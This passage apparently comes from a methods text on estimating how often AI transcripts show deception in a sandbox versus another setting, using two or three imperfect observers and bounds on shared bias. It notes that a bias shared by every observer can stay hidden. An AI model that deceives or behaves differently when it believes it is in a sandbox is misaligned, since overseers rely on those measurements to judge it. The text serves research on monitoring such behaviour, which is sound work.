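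The method assumes that each observer has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in both settings. If these rates can differ between settings, there are ten unknowns and still only six figures to estimate them from.

When an observer's bias changes with the setting, the method sometimes produces an impossible estimate. Suppose the true rate of deception is 5% in both settings, but the first observer's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10% in the sandbox and the second's rises from 1% to 3%. The equations then give the first observer a false-alarm rate of −15%. But a bias that all observers share in one setting can be completely hidden. If the true rate is again 5% in both settings, but another 3% of sandbox transcripts are honest and look deceptive to every observer, the method estimates 8% in the sandbox and 5% in the other setting, and it fits the data perfectly.

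If three observers score the same transcripts, the analyst can drop the constant-accuracy assumption. Each setting then has seven independent figures and seven unknowns, so the error rates can differ between settings. The observers must still make their mistakes independently, and transcripts that look deceptive to everyone would distort the estimates in the same way.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the two-observer method on computer classifiers, using data sets with known answers. Some of the estimated error rates were close. But in the breast cancer data, the true share of positive cases, which is what an analyst comparing settings wants to know, fell outside the estimated interval in both populations. The method is better suited to checking other estimates than to replacing known answers.

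### Bounds on the remaining bias

If known answers and outcomes aren't available, the analyst can still state how large a shared bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose full crossing gives an estimated setting effect of 3 points, and the shared bias differs between the two settings by at most *K*. The true effect is then between 3 − *K* and 3 + *K*. This limit is easier to defend than the one for nested reports, which also had to cover every difference between auditors and users. But the average shifts of about 3 points that Gupta and colleagues found would bring the lower end to zero.

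Limits on the error rates can be more informative. Suppose the auditors' hit rate is between 70% and 90% and their false-alarm rate is between 4% and 8%. If both rates are the same in the two settings, the auditors' figures of 9% and 12% imply a true setting effect of 3.5 to 4.8 points. If the rates can differ between settings, the effect could be anywhere from −2.7 to 10.9 points. Both calculations use the same limits, so the wider range comes entirely from letting the rates differ.
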